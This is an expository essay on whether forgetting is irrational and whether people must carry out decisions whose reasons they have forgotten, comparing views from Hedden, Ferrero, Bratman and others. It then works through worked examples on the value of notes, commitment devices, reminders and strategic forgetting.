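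Hedden discusses a similar case, in which a racial bias makes someone selectively forget evidence. If she still has the bias, she is irrational for having it. But he thinks her resulting belief can be rational, just as it could be if the bias had kept her away from the bookshops where she might have found the evidence. He distinguishes both cases from ignoring evidence that one still has, which is irrational. This is a reasonable defence of her resulting belief, but it does much less to defend her forgetting, since the person who avoids bookshops never had the evidence to forget.

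Carr's other main example is someone whose beliefs change completely and at random every minute. She would say she came from Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph, but at each moment her beliefs are consistent. Carr thinks this person is plainly doing worse than someone with stable beliefs. Hedden imagines a demon that keeps changing a person's experiences and erasing her memory of the changes, and he accepts that her beliefs should change each time.

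One might object to Carr that people cannot help forgetting. Carr answers that someone who cannot stop believing contradictions still falls short of rationality, because rationality concerns how well a person's beliefs work, not whether the person is to blame. Someone building a robot to gather information would program it to keep what it learned, even if no robot could do so perfectly.

Carr compares the requirements of rationality to traffic laws. Drivers should not get speeding tickets, but those who get one should pay it, and those who do not pay should go to their court hearing. A driver caught speeding can no longer have a perfect record, but she can still do what the law now requires. Likewise, people's beliefs should fit together both over time and at each moment, and someone who cannot manage both should at least have beliefs that fit together now. So the diner who has forgotten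 her meal falls short of the ideal, but she responds well to forgetting if she is now 10% confident that she had spaghetti. She would make a further mistake if she insisted that she had spaghetti because an ideal person would still know it.

Even an ideal person might have reason to lose information in exchange for something better. Carr describes a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have a 3/4 chance of landing heads. You learn how it landed, your colleague learns whether it is fair, and you may swap your knowledge for hers. If it landed heads, your expected squared error over the four possibilities is 0.48 if you keep what you know and 0.275 if you swap, so swapping makes your beliefs more accurate on average. If it landed tails, the figures are about 0.44 and 0.71, so you should keep what you know. Carr leaves open whether a theory of rational belief should allow such swaps.

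Schwarz reaches a similar view of ordinary forgetting. Ideal agents never forget, just as they never need to work on a mathematical problem, because they already know the answer. But people have limited memories, so it can be rational for them to discard what they are unlikely to need.

### What the forgetful agent does next

Suppose that a year after her dinner, someone offers the diner a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if she had spaghetti that night. If she has no trace of the meal left, Hedden's rule gives her a credence of 10%, so the ticket is worth 10 cents to her and she should refuse it. An agent that met Carr's ideal would still remember the meal and buy the ticket. But the diner has forgotten, so she should also refuse on Carr's view, acting on her 10% credence.

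Suppose she still feels sure that she had spaghetti, though she cannot remember eating it. Schwarz's principle supports keeping the belief and buying the ticket. Hedden can often agree, because her confidence is part of her present state of mind. If she rarely feels this sure about an old dinner when she is wrong, her confidence is good evidence that she had spaghetti. The two views lead to different acts only when a belief survives the forgetting but having it is no evidence that it is true, as when the mountain traveller knows that she would feel just as sure that she had come by the mountains if she had come by the sea.

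Lingering confidence can also help someone who has forgotten whether she made a decision after careful research or a quick look. If she is still as confident in it as she was at the time, she may be able to infer from her confidence which method she used.

In the match-nature game, an agent that mistakenly continues after left is like the diner with no trace of her meal. An ideal agent would still remember that chance went left and would guess L. The forgetful agent has only its plan to go by, so it should guess R, even though R is wrong this time.

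## Is there a rational duty to carry out a decision one no longer understands?

The forgetful agent that guesses R follows its plan because the plan is evidence of what it has forgotten. People may also have a duty to carry out a past decision, apart from any evidence it provides, just as they have a duty to keep a promise. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house should turn up even if she can no longer remember why she agreed. If deciding is like making a promise to oneself, a person should still have a duty to carry out a decision after forgetting the reasons for it.

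Suppose Ruth finds an entry from January in her diary in May: "Decided for good: Adams will mend the roof, not Brown." She had forgotten making this decision, and the entry doesn't remind her of her reasons. She still wants what she wanted in January, a sound roof at a fair price. From what she remembers of the two roofers, she slightly prefers Brown, and she has to ring one of them today.

### Deciding ahead as a division of labour

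Ferrero starts from the observation that deliberation takes time and information, and people have more of both on some days than on others. They can deliberate when conditions are good and act on the result later. In his view, this division of labour between earlier and later selves explains why decisions have authority, and not only why they are useful.

Ferrero borrows the idea of an exclusionary reason from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Most reasons count for or against an act, as a low price counts in favour of hiring Brown. An exclusionary reason is a reason to disregard some of these ordinary reasons. Ferrero argues that a valid decision gives a person both a reason to act as she decided and an exclusionary reason to disregard everything else that bears on the choice. She can rely on her memory of the decision or on any other reliable record, such as a diary.

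Excluding reasons is different from outweighing them. If Ruth weighed the entry against Brown's price, his good manners and his living nearby, enough small points in his favour could outweigh it. When she treats the entry as exclusionary, she ignores those points, which makes sense if she already considered them in January, because she would otherwise be counting them twice.

Commands work in a similar way, since a soldier who obeys an order leaves his own opinion of it out of account. But an order can bind him even if he would never have chosen the act himself. Ferrero thinks that Ruth may rely on her decision only under four conditions:

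- In January she was not irrational or acting against her own better judgement.
- Her conditions for deciding were good enough then and have not improved since.
- She decided on the basis of what she cares about now.
- She can reasonably expect that she would reach the same conclusion again if she thought it through in conditions as good as January's.

For the last condition, she has to ask what she would conclude with the time and information she had in January, not what she would conclude today. Today, in a hurry and without the roofers' quotes, she would pick Brown. If that were enough to cancel the decision, decisions would lose their authority just when people most need them.

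A decision therefore has authority only if it is probably right by her own standards, so its authority is much weaker than a promise's. Even without the exclusion, someone who gave the entry its proper weight as evidence, without counting old points twice, would nearly always hire the same roofer. Ferrero himself says that decisions mainly affect how a person comes to see what she should do. Agents who could always deliberate perfectly would not need to divide the work. For everyone else, the exclusion is useful because leaving the question closed saves effort and avoids the risk of redoing the work badly.

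### When the authority lapses

The considerations that a valid exclusionary reason excludes cannot outweigh it, but Ruth can set the reason aside if she suspects that one of the four conditions fails. The diary might be inaccurate, or she might have been misinformed in January. She does not have to check for such problems constantly, because that would defeat the purpose of deciding in advance. Ferrero expects her only to stay alert to the most obvious ones, such as a glaring mistake in her original reasoning or a catastrophe that changes her priorities.

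Ruth should reconsider only if her position is better overall than it was in January. New information does not automatically make it better. She may have known in January that she could learn more by waiting, and concluded that it was not worth the trouble. If a leaflet about roof tiles now arrives, it is probably the kind of information she chose to do without.

If her husband asks why she is hiring Adams, "because I decided to" is not enough. Ferrero says she should either show that she is entitled to rely on the decision or go back to the merits of the two roofers. Someone who never questions her past decisions has handed control to her past self, which Ferrero regards as a corruption of the division of labour.

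Arbitrary choices have no such authority. Ferrero describes a driver who picks one of two equally good routes to a party and tells a friend where to wait. The driver should keep to that route because the friend is waiting there, not because he picked it. Before he told the friend, he could have changed his mind freely. So if Ruth had written in her diary "nothing to choose between them, picked Adams", she could ring Brown instead, unless she had already arranged something with Adams.

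One of Ferrero's requirements is that a person have a continuing sense that her original reasons still hold, even if she can no longer state them. The less she remembers, the harder it is for her to tell whether they do, and so whether her decision still has any authority. Maria has some basis for thinking her reasons still hold, because she remembers studying the small print and can ask whether the funds have changed since. Ruth doesn't know what her reason was. It probably still holds if it was that Adams does better work, but it may have stopped holding in March if it was that Brown had injured his back.

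### Stable intentions and when to reconsider

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives plans a larger role because people build further arrangements on them, which they can do only if the plans stay fairly stable. In his early work, he judged habits of reconsidering by how well they serve a person in the long run. He later proposed a stricter rule, which Ferrero (2012) discusses in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*. Under this rule, dropping an intention is always irrational if one has been confident all along that one's grounds adequately support it.

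Ferrero thinks this can mean two things. If Ruth can see for herself that the grounds favour Adams, she should hire him whether or not she ever decided to, so the old intention adds nothing. If she only trusts that she had good grounds, Bratman's rule is close to Ferrero's own. Under Ferrero's rule, when thinking takes a lot of time or effort, a person should keep an intention if she believes that her memory has preserved it correctly and that it is still justified. She can usually judge whether it is still justified by asking whether she is in a better position to decide now than she was then.

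Bratman and Ferrero disagree about whether an agent must stick to her plan when another option is equally good. Suppose Ruth has remembered all along that she chose Adams, and she considers the two roofers equally good. Bratman's rule still requires her to hire Adams. He argues that someone who switches from one plan to another equally good plan is not governing her own life over time. Ferrero replies that Ruth would not be irrational to switch on any single occasion, because she would be exchanging one well-supported option for another. Constant switching wastes effort, but that only supports a general policy of sticking to plans, with exceptions.

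Richard Holton focuses on resolutions, intentions people form to resist desires they expect to have later. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he argues that it is reasonable to have a habit of not reconsidering a resolution when faced with the desire it was meant to defeat. Reconsidering can be reasonable if the original reasons no longer hold, or if circumstances turn out very different from what one expected.

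The words "for good" in Ruth's diary could be a sign of a resolution. Perhaps she knew in January that Brown was charming and would call round to talk her into hiring him. Her slight preference for him would then be what she meant to resist. But she may have written "for good" because she was tired of the subject. Holton's advice is easy to follow for someone who remembers why she made her resolution. Ruth has forgotten, so she can't tell whether her preference is a temptation or a sensible second thought.

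### The past self as another person

Hedden's account of belief after forgetting is part of a broader view, time-slice rationality, on which a decision cannot bind a later self. As Podgorski (2016) explains in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Hedden also holds that a person's beliefs about her own past attitudes should play the same role in her thinking as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

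Ruth should treat the diary entry as she would a note from a sister who has the same kind of house, wants the same things from a roofer, and researched roofers in January. That advice may well be enough to settle the question. But it is only advice, so Ruth may hire Brown if she has better reason to.

Hedden supports this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A machine destroys a traveller's body and builds two exact duplicates in different cities. Philosophers disagree about whether the traveller survives as one duplicate, both or neither. Hedden argues that we can work out what each duplicate should believe without settling that question, because we need to know only each one's evidence.

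Another argument is that rational advice should be usable. Doody (2019) points out in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* that "buy the winning lottery ticket" is good advice that nobody can follow. Someone who has forgotten yesterday's plans can't follow "carry out the plans you made yesterday" either. They can follow "carry out the plans you believe you made yesterday", but that advice concerns only what they believe now. Suppose Adams forged Ruth's entry. Ruth never made a decision, so she has no duty to carry one out. Yet if she has no reason to suspect a forgery, relying on the entry is as reasonable as if she had written it herself.

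DiGiovanni defends Hedden's view in a blog post that applies it to choices. On this view, an earlier and a later self usually have the same values but different evidence, and no single point of view is authoritative for both. The later self should do what is best given what she knows then. Forming an intention does not oblige her to carry it out, just as announcing support for a social norm does not oblige other people to follow it.

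DiGiovanni's main example is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. Beforehand, the agent wants to be someone who will leave the $1,000 behind, so that the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other box. When she chooses, she can see the $1,000,000, and taking both boxes gains her another $1,000. DiGiovanni thinks she should take both. Her earlier self should have bound her to leave the $1,000 if it could, but an intention alone does not bind her.

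One might object that people constantly get their later selves to do things, such as going to the gym. DiGiovanni answers that in these cases the later self has her own reasons to go along. Once she has made the effort to get to the gym, going home seems worse than working out. Someone who has promised to keep a secret will usually find that her conscience makes her want to keep it. DiGiovanni accepts that it could be useful to convince oneself in advance that plans are binding, but denies that this would make them binding.

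This view also changes how we should judge losses that build up over time. In an example from Doody, you pay five cents to trade your banana for an apple, then another five cents to trade back, so you end up with the same banana and ten cents less. As Hedden does with Dutch books, DiGiovanni treats such a loss as the work of two agents, neither of whom controlled the whole sequence. The earlier self may refuse the first trade if she expects the second, but the later self has no duty to make up for a trade already made.

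In the transparent-boxes case, the later self overrules the earlier one because she can now see what is in the boxes, whereas Ruth knows less than she did in January. If she acts on everything she knows now, she must take into account that a better-informed person with the same aims chose Adams. So even on DiGiovanni's view she should probably hire Adams, because a careful decision is likely to be better evidence than a slight preference.

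Ferrero later moved some way towards this position. In *Diachronic Structural Rationality* (2014), he describes the earlier self as a kind of adviser whose decisions the present self can veto. He even suggests that a person could in principle take over someone else's intention in the same way, if she could justify it by her own present concerns. On that account, it may not matter much whether Ruth or her sister wrote the entry.

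### Reasoning takes time

Podgorski accepts that what a person ought to believe at any moment may depend only on her state of mind at that moment, but he denies that this rules out requirements over time. He compares Hedden's argument to Zeno's paradox of the arrow: an arrow does not move at any single instant, so it never moves. If a police officer shouts "Don't move!", a person cannot disobey at any single instant, but she can easily disobey over two seconds. Podgorski thinks some rational requirements similarly apply to processes such as reasoning.

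In one of Podgorski's examples, Minnie loves to break her promises, but she is superstitious and always keeps those she makes on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and she promises to come to your party. You start to form the belief that she will come. At the moment you finish, you forget the date, and your remaining evidence suggests that she will stay away. Podgorski argues that you were still right to form the belief that she will come, because you were responding to the evidence you had while you were forming it. He thinks this is true even if you knew you were about to forget the date.

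This argument gives good support to the claim that we can evaluate a process of reasoning as a whole, but much less to the claim that Ruth must carry out her decision. Minnie's case is about belief, and the lost evidence is out of date for only an instant. Podgorski accepts that you may have to give up the belief afterwards. Ruth finished deliberating four months ago and is not in the middle of any process that began then.

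In a 2017 article on partial plans, Justin Snedegar raised a problem that concerns action more directly. People often decide on a goal long before they decide how to achieve it. For example, someone who intends to visit Rome next year need not choose a flight today, or on any other particular day. But if she keeps the intention and never makes arrangements, she seems to have gone wrong. Snedegar argues that this failure is hard to explain with a theory of rationality that applies only to single moments.

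A defender of time-slice rationality could say that someone who intends to go but never books goes wrong on the last day she can still book, when her intention and her failure to book finally conflict. This answer covers cases with a clear deadline, but it is less convincing when the opportunity fades gradually. In either case, the problem arises only while she still has the goal, so it does not show that a person who has forgotten her goal must take it up again.

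### Why breaking a plan can look irrational

If people have no duty to be consistent over time, we need another explanation for why the trader with the banana looks foolish. Doody looks for one by comparing two game shows. In each, you put a $50 voucher in one of two boxes and then choose which box to take home.

In one show, you know that box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put the voucher in box B. Then you change your mind and take the skiing holiday without the voucher. In the other show, a die determines where the prizes go. The holiday you prefer has a 5/6 chance of being in box B, so you put the voucher there. The holiday turns out to be in box A, so you take that box and lose the voucher.

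You lose $50 both times, and each of your choices can be reasonable when you make it. In the skiing case, this requires that you thought you were at least as likely to keep your preference as to change it. Yet changing your mind about the skiing seems irrational, while losing to the die seems merely unlucky. According to Doody, they seem different because you could have hidden your loss in the skiing case by taking the beach holiday and the voucher, and everyone would have thought that things had gone as you planned. In the other show, the audience knows the odds and can see that you lost a bet whichever box you take.

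Doody argues that people want to be able to tell a flattering and believable story about themselves. They depend on cooperation, and nobody wants a partner who is unpredictable or keeps losing bets. Over time they have come to want such a story for its own sake. Someone with this desire has a present reason to stick to her plans, and that reason can easily look like a duty to her past self.

Hiring Brown will make Ruth look fickle if she has told the whole street that Adams is coming, but she has much less to hide if nobody else knows about the diary entry. Doody's account therefore predicts that people will feel a stronger pull towards decisions they have announced than towards those they find in a private diary, whereas a duty to carry out one's decisions would apply equally to both.

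### Does acting on an old decision need a justification?

Some philosophers believe that decisions must create new reasons, because otherwise a person who follows an old decision would be taking orders from her past self. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, discuss several attempts to explain these reasons. David Velleman holds that we can control our future conduct without manipulating ourselves only if our decisions give our later selves a reason to act on them. Sarah Paul argues that someone who goes back on a decision between equally good options gets evidence that her decisions don't settle what she does, which may make it harder for her to rely on them when she needs to resist temptation.

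Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that these reasons are of the wrong kind. Someone decides at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch because it will be delicious. On Paul's account, she then eats it partly to protect her ability to make decisions. They add that creating a reason for someone can be a way of forcing her, as when a robber who demands "your money or your life" gives his victim a reason to hand over the money.

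In their view, the problem does not exist, because the person who decided at breakfast is the same person who eats at lunchtime. She is acting on an intention she formed freely, not following someone else's orders, so she needs no special duty to explain why her act is her own. Hedden starts from the opposite position and compares a past self to another person, but both positions undermine the same argument for a duty to carry out decisions.

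Their answer works best for someone who still has her intention when she acts. Ruth lost hers and has only read about it. If she now rings Adams, she could be described as resuming her own plan or as forming a new one on good advice. She is free to ring Adams either way, and whether she should depends on other things, such as how much she knew in January.

### Is it a fault to forget a decision?

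If Ruth had never opened her diary, she would have hired Brown without hesitation. Ferrero argues that she would not have been irrational in the sense of having conflicting attitudes. Ferrero thinks the ordinary requirements of consistency apply only to attitudes a person still has. For example, someone who intends to do something, and knows that it requires a certain step, should intend to take that step. But Ruth would no longer have intended to hire Adams, so nothing in her mind would have conflicted with ringing Brown.

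In his 2014 article, Ferrero adds one requirement that does concern the past. A person should not reject an intention or belief that she remembers unless she has some reason to doubt her memory or her original judgement. If she did this regularly, she could never build on anything she had worked out before. Forgetting is different because she has not rejected anything. He considers it a more basic failure, since such requirements apply only to people whose memory works.

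John Broome proposes a stricter requirement, that someone who intends to do something must either keep the intention or reconsider whether to do it, unless something cancels the intention in the meantime. Ruth did neither between January and May, so she violated this requirement by forgetting.

Ferrero points out that someone who has forgotten an intention is under no requirement to have it now, and concludes that there is no requirement against forgetting. A published objection is that this conclusion follows only if a requirement over time must apply directly to the person at the later moment. It might instead apply to the whole period, as "Don't move!" does. Ruth could then have failed to meet the requirement between January and May, even though she was not required to do anything about it in May.

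The objection shows a gap in Ferrero's argument, but not that there is a requirement against forgetting. Such a requirement would also be of little use to Ruth in May because, like Carr's ideal of never losing evidence, it would describe what she had failed to do without settling which roofer to ring.

### Which roofer should Ruth ring?

The table compares three positions on four versions of the story. In each version, Ruth has forgotten her reasons.

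| Version | A decision divides the work of deliberation | Bratman's rule of stability | Time-slice rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| She decided carefully and forgot the decision until she read the entry | Adams, without reopening the question | does not apply, because she no longer had the intention | Adams, if the entry is better evidence than her present impression |
| She decided carefully and has remembered the decision | Adams, without reopening the question | Adams, if she still trusts her grounds | Adams, on the same condition |
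| She has remembered the decision, but it was a toss-up and still is | either | Adams | either |
| She is now much better informed than in January | think again | think again | go by what she knows now |

In the third version, Ruth does not regard her slight preference for Brown as a reason to hire him. If she did, the two roofers would no longer be tied, and Bratman's rule would not clearly require her to stick with Adams.

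The positions often support the same action for different reasons. When Ruth remembers a careful decision, Ferrero would have her ring Adams because she has already done the work of deciding, Bratman because she should not drop a plan she still considers well founded, and Hedden because the evidence favours Adams. The clearest disagreement about what to do is over ties, where her choice makes the least difference to the roof.

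Ferrero's two papers together imply that, in the original version of the case, Ruth has a good reason to ring Adams but would not be inconsistent if she rang Brown. The diary is a reliable record, so she may act on it without thinking it through again. But the rule about keeping intentions does not apply to her, because she had lost this intention.

Paul's argument would give Ruth some reason to ring Adams even in a tie, to protect her trust in her own decisions. This reason seems weaker if she had forgotten the decision, because ringing Brown would then be evidence of poor memory more than weak will. If she remembers writing the entry in a temper after arguing with Brown about parking, she can no longer assume it reflects careful judgement. Ferrero, Bratman and Hedden could then all agree that she may ring Brown.

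## When is it worth binding oneself or leaving a note before forgetting?

Ruth could have made her choice in May easier by acting differently in January. She could have signed a contract with Adams, so that hiring Brown would cost her the deposit. Such a contract is a commitment device, which removes or penalises a later option. She could also have written down why she preferred Adams, so that in May she would have the fact she had forgotten, but her note recorded only the decision.

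### What each remedy is worth

Piccione and Rubinstein ruled out notes and other external aids, which let them leave aside how much a better memory is worth. We can calculate this value in the match-nature game.

An agent that revises its plan after seeing left, and then forgets the revision and guesses R, averages −1. If it can bind itself to the best plan before chance moves, it averages 3, so binding raises its average by up to 4 per game. It only needs to give up the option of guessing L, because it will then see after left that continuing leads to −6, and will choose to stop. If it gave up R instead, it would be left with the second-best plan, which averages 2.5.

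A one-word note, "left" or "right", is worth more, since the agent then averages 3.5, the same as with a good memory. A note with only the instruction "guess L" or "guess R" works just as well.

Binding can replace a note if the agent waits until it has seen chance's move. After left, it can give up the option of guessing R and safely continue, and after right it can give up L. This also averages 3.5. An agent that binds itself before seeing the move averages only 3.

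| | No remedy | Bound in advance to the best plan | Reliable note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-nature: agent keeps its plan | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Match-nature: agent revises, then forgets that it did | −1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Match-nature: agent foresees that it will revise, and allows for it | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Driver: keeps the best plan | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Driver: uses the only time-consistent rule | 32/27 | 4/3 | 4 |

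An agent that would keep its plan anyway gains nothing by binding itself, because it would do the same things without binding. It can still gain from a note, which lets it do something that no plan without a note allows. In the match-nature game, the note is worth 0.5 to it. If remembering reduced its payoff by more than this, as it can in the computational games of Halpern and Pass, the agent would do better to forget.

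The absentminded driver gains only about 0.15 by binding himself to the best plan instead of using the time-consistent rule. Full memory would add another 8/3, or about 2.67, and he could get all of it by making a pencil mark on the dashboard as he passes the first exit. A commitment device that can only force him to do the same thing at every exit could make him worse off, because the best it can do is make him always drive on, for a payoff of 1.

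### A note that may get lost

Suppose a note in the match-nature game survives with probability q, and the agent guesses R whenever it finds no note. Continuing after nature moves left is then worthwhile only if q is above 8/9. The same threshold applies if the agent relies on an intention that it might forget.

It can do better by writing a note every time and guessing L if the note is missing. Losing the note then does no harm after left, and after right it means getting −2 instead of 4. The average is

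(3 + 4q − 2(1 − q))/2 = 0.5 + 3q,

which is more than 3 if q is above 5/6. If nine notes out of ten survive, this habit averages 3.2, compared with 3.05 for guessing R when the note is missing. An agent that starts using notes should therefore also reconsider what to do without one.

The driver can benefit from a much less reliable note. Suppose he exits if he sees his pencil mark and rolls his die as before if he doesn't. His average payoff is then 4/3 × (1 + q), where q is the chance that the mark survives, so even a one-in-ten chance raises it from 1.33 to 1.47. If the mark rubs off, he is no worse off than if he had never made it. The agent in the match-nature game takes a bigger risk, because it has to turn down a guaranteed 2 before it knows whether its note will survive.

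### When binding costs more than it saves

Binding also prevents good changes of plan. Suppose that after chance moves left, a bystander sometimes offers to remind the agent of that move when it has to guess. With this help the agent can continue and get 3, but if it has bound itself to stop, it gets only 2.

Let s be the proportion of these games in which the bystander turns up, and r the proportion in which the agent would revise without help and end up with −6. Binding loses 1 in the first case and gains 8 in the second, so it is worthwhile only if 8r > s. If the bystander turns up half the time, the agent should bind itself if it would otherwise revise without help in more than one game in sixteen. If it would never revise without help, any chance of the bystander turning up is a reason not to bind itself.

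A fine for continuing would be no better than a lock. An agent about to continue by mistake expects to get 3, the same as an agent with real help, so any fine large enough to stop one would also stop the other. A useful device would have to allow continuing when the bystander is there.

### Do people foresee that they will forget?

People will go to trouble or expense to guard against forgetting only if they expect to forget. In a 2011 experiment described in *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination* (Ericson 2014), Keith Ericson offered people a payment that they had to remember to claim later. Their choices, made with money at stake, implied that they saw at least a 75% chance of remembering, but only about half claimed the money. Ericson also cites a study by Robert Letzler and Joshua Tasoff in which people expected to claim rebates about 80% of the time but did so about 30% of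 the time.

Mistakes of this size greatly reduce what people will pay for a reminder. If the payment is $20 and someone has a 50% chance of remembering it, a reminder that always works is worth $10. If she believes her chance is 75%, she will pay at most $5. With the rebate figures, the reminder would be worth $14 and she would pay only $4. (This assumes that everyone who failed to claim had forgotten. Some may have remembered but kept putting it off.)

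Shoppers seem to make the same mistake. *The Functions and Dysfunctions of Reminders* reports that consumers are too confident that they will remember what they meant to buy and often go without a shopping list when they need one.

But people do not always overrate their memories. In *Strategic reminder setting for time-based intentions*, participants were underconfident when they had to remember something for only a short time. As the delay grew, they became less confident and set more reminders, which is a sensible response to a harder task. However, the less confident participants did not set significantly more reminders than the others. Taking part in a memory experiment may also make people more alert to forgetting than having a rebate form in a drawer does.

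### When reminders encourage delay

Forgetting often occurs together with the problem of changing preferences, which Strotz studied. Many people give extra weight to the present, so they plan to do an unpleasant task tomorrow and then put it off when tomorrow comes. Ericson combines this present bias with forgetting. In his model, a person can do a task once, which is unpleasant now but benefits her later. Each day she has some chance of forgetting the task, after which only a reminder can bring it back to mind.

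Suppose the task costs 50 and later brings 100, and she counts anything in the future at 80% of its value. Doing it today is worth 0.8 × 100 − 50 = 30 to her. Waiting until tomorrow seems to be worth 0.8 × (100 − 50) = 40, multiplied by her chance of remembering. If she thinks this chance is 70%, waiting is worth 28 and she does the task today, but if she thinks it is 90%, waiting is worth 36 and she waits.

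Tomorrow she will reason the same way. If she does not foresee this, she will put the task off until the last possible day. Suppose that day is ten days away and her chance of remembering from one day to the next really is 90%. She has only a 35% chance of remembering the task by then. Judged without the bias towards the present, her prospects are worth about 17, compared with 50 if she had acted at once. With the worse memory she would have acted at once, because she would not have dared to wait.

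A shorter deadline would help her more than a slightly better memory. If the last day were three days away, she would remember the task 73% of the time. Zaidi's *Top of Mind in Task-Based Environments and Choice Under Risk* describes a model, developed with Jeff Holman, in which overconfidence about memory can likewise make people less likely to do a task when they have longer to complete it.

Ericson distinguishes between reminders that people expect and reminders that surprise them. Only an expected reminder can encourage delay, because people count on it. Someone who knows that she procrastinates may therefore have good reason to refuse one, even if it is free. But someone without present bias is better off knowing that a reminder will come, since she can then safely wait for a convenient day.

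The best time for a surprise reminder also depends on whether the person tends to procrastinate. Ericson simulates a task with a deadline in period 15, a benefit of 1 and a cost that varies between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone without present bias does the task in the first period about 74% of the time. If she has not done it by period 4, she has probably forgotten, so that is the best time to remind her. Someone who procrastinates without realising it does the task in the first period only 19% of the time. The best time to remind her is the last period, because after an earlier reminder she would put the task off and might forget it again.

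Writing a note is a task that people can put off. Suppose a note would be worth 10 to someone without present bias. She will write it today if the effort, measured on the same scale, is less than 10. Someone who counts everything after today at 80% of its value will write it today only if the effort is less than 8. If the effort is 9, she will plan every day to write it tomorrow. In the published version of the article, Ericson (2017) uses this to explain why people don't set up reminders that would benefit them greatly. He also warns that researchers who assume perfect memory will misjudge how present-biased people are, because they will expect too many people to finish a task by its deadline.

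### Personal rules and the record of past acts

Some people try to bind themselves with a rule that nobody else enforces, such as never smoking. It is not obvious why such a rule should ever work. Bénabou and Tirole (2001), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, offer an explanation that depends on forgetting. People are bad at recalling how strong a past craving was, but they remember fairly well what they did about it. A smoker therefore judges her willpower by her past behaviour, much as Baliga and Ely's investor infers a project's forgotten value from what he paid to start it.

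In their model, she decides each morning whether to try not to smoke that day. In the afternoon the craving gets stronger, and she either holds out or gives in. Holding out for only the morning is not worth the discomfort, so she tries only if she thinks she has a good chance of lasting the day. If she gives in this afternoon, she will conclude tomorrow that her will is weak, and will smoke first thing instead of trying again.

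Suppose the relief from giving in today is worth 3 more to her than holding out, and tomorrow's attempt is worth 5. If she is sure to remember giving in, she will hold out. If she would remember it only half the time, her expected loss is 2.5, so she will give in. With these figures, the rule works only if she is more than 60% likely to remember breaking it.

A journal can therefore help her even if she never has a lapse to record, because she knows she would read about it later. Bénabou and Tirole interpret weekly confession and twelve-step programmes partly in this way, since both make people think about what they have done. They also recommend rules that make lapses easy to notice. "One cigarette after each meal" is better than "three a day" because she does not have to keep count. Once she has broken the rule, however, she has a reason to forget the lapse or find an excuse for it. Psychologists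 have observed that keeping a journal often reduces impulsive behaviour, which fits this account, though a journal could also help by reminding people of their goals.

External constraints can make personal rules harder to keep later. Bénabou and Tirole argue that people whose parents or society always controlled them behave well at the time, but get no chance to learn whether they could do so on their own. Similarly, if a smoker's cigarettes are locked in a drawer she can't open, she learns little about her willpower from a week without smoking.

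Personal rules can also become too rigid. Someone who goes jogging every day should make an exception when she is ill. But if she expects to doubt later whether she was really ill, she may go anyway to prove that she is not weak-willed. Bénabou and Tirole explain compulsive behaviour this way, including that of workaholics and misers. If she recorded her temperature along with the missed run ("stayed in, temperature of 39"), she could more easily allow herself a justified exception.

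### Choosing to forget

People sometimes try to forget things on purpose, for example by avoiding whatever reminds them of a failure. Bénabou and Tirole describe a group in which two-thirds receive bad news about their ability and three-quarters of these manage to forget it. Five-sixths of the group then remember no bad news, and two-fifths of those are able. If they know how common such forgetting is, they will each put their chance of being able at two-fifths, which is more than the one-third they started with. This hurts the people who are able, because they can no longer trust their own good record. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that such forgetting can be worthwhile when people's tasks are very hard relative to their willpower, since it keeps them from giving up. It makes them worse off if the tasks are only moderately hard and present bias is mild.

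A better memory never lowers the value of a single agent's best plan, because the agent can always ignore what it remembers, but it can lower that value when other people are involved. Berker and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who is deciding whether to trust an investment bot called Bobble. She begins with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a little compensation. If it cooperates, it gets her money and can then invest it for both of them or steal it.

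Suppose walking away gives Alice 1 and Bobble nothing, while cheating in the trial gives Alice 2 and Bobble nothing. If Bobble cooperates throughout, both get 10. If it runs off with the money, it gets 15 and Alice gets nothing.

If Bobble cannot remember whether the trial is over, it has to follow the same rule during the trial and after it. When it cheats with probability p, its average payoff is (1 − p)(15p + 10(1 − p)) = 10 − 5p − 5p², which is highest when it never cheats. Alice can therefore trust it, and both get 10. If Bobble has perfect recall, it will cooperate in the trial and then take the money. Alice foresees this and walks away, which leaves both worse off.

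Forgetting helps Bobble only because Alice knows about it. Schlegel and Sun imagine a pill that erases selected memories. Players can choose whether to take it, and everyone else sees when a player does. A player who doesn't take it remembers everything.

One of Schlegel and Sun's applications is selling information. A buyer wants to inspect a tip before paying for it, but afterward he has no reason to pay. Suppose half of all tips are worth 10 to him, the rest are worthless, and the seller asks for 6. He will not buy a tip unseen, because it is worth only 5 on average. With the forgetting pill, he can inspect the tip on the condition that he forgets it unless he pays. He then buys only the good tips, gaining 4 on each, and the seller gets 6. Schlegel and Sun also consider bargaining, where a player who forgets earlier offers cannot gain a reputation for toughness by holding out.

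This works only if the player really forgets. People cannot prove they have forgotten something, and a computer program could keep a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun suggest running such programs on secure hardware that lets outsiders check which program is running, though they note that researchers have found ways to extract information from such hardware.

### Which remedy to choose

An instruction is often as useful as a fact, but it can fail when circumstances change. Suppose the tunnel is normally worth 6, and the driver who has to cross the river writes "take the tunnel" both when the bridge is closed and worth 0 and when roadworks reduce its value to 5. The instruction is right in both cases. One day, though, she sees a sign at the junction warning of delays that reduce the tunnel's value to 2. She should now take the bridge if it is open, but she can't tell from the note whether it is.

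Suppose there are delays in the tunnel. If she knows only that she told herself to take the tunnel, and the two reasons are equally likely, she should take the bridge, which is worth 2.5 on average. If she had written down the reason, she would take the tunnel when the bridge was closed and the bridge when there were roadworks, for an average of 3.5. The reason is therefore worth 1 more than the instruction when there are delays, and nothing more when there are none. If delays occur on one day in ten, writing down the reason is worth an extra effort of up to 0.1.

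Leaving an instruction is better than recording the facts when there are too many facts to write down and they are unlikely to change. Maria could not copy out all the small print, but she could write "older fund, after two days' reading". She could also judge from this note how much weight to give her decision in December. If the choice depends on one fact that may change, such as a fund's annual charge, she should write down that fact too.

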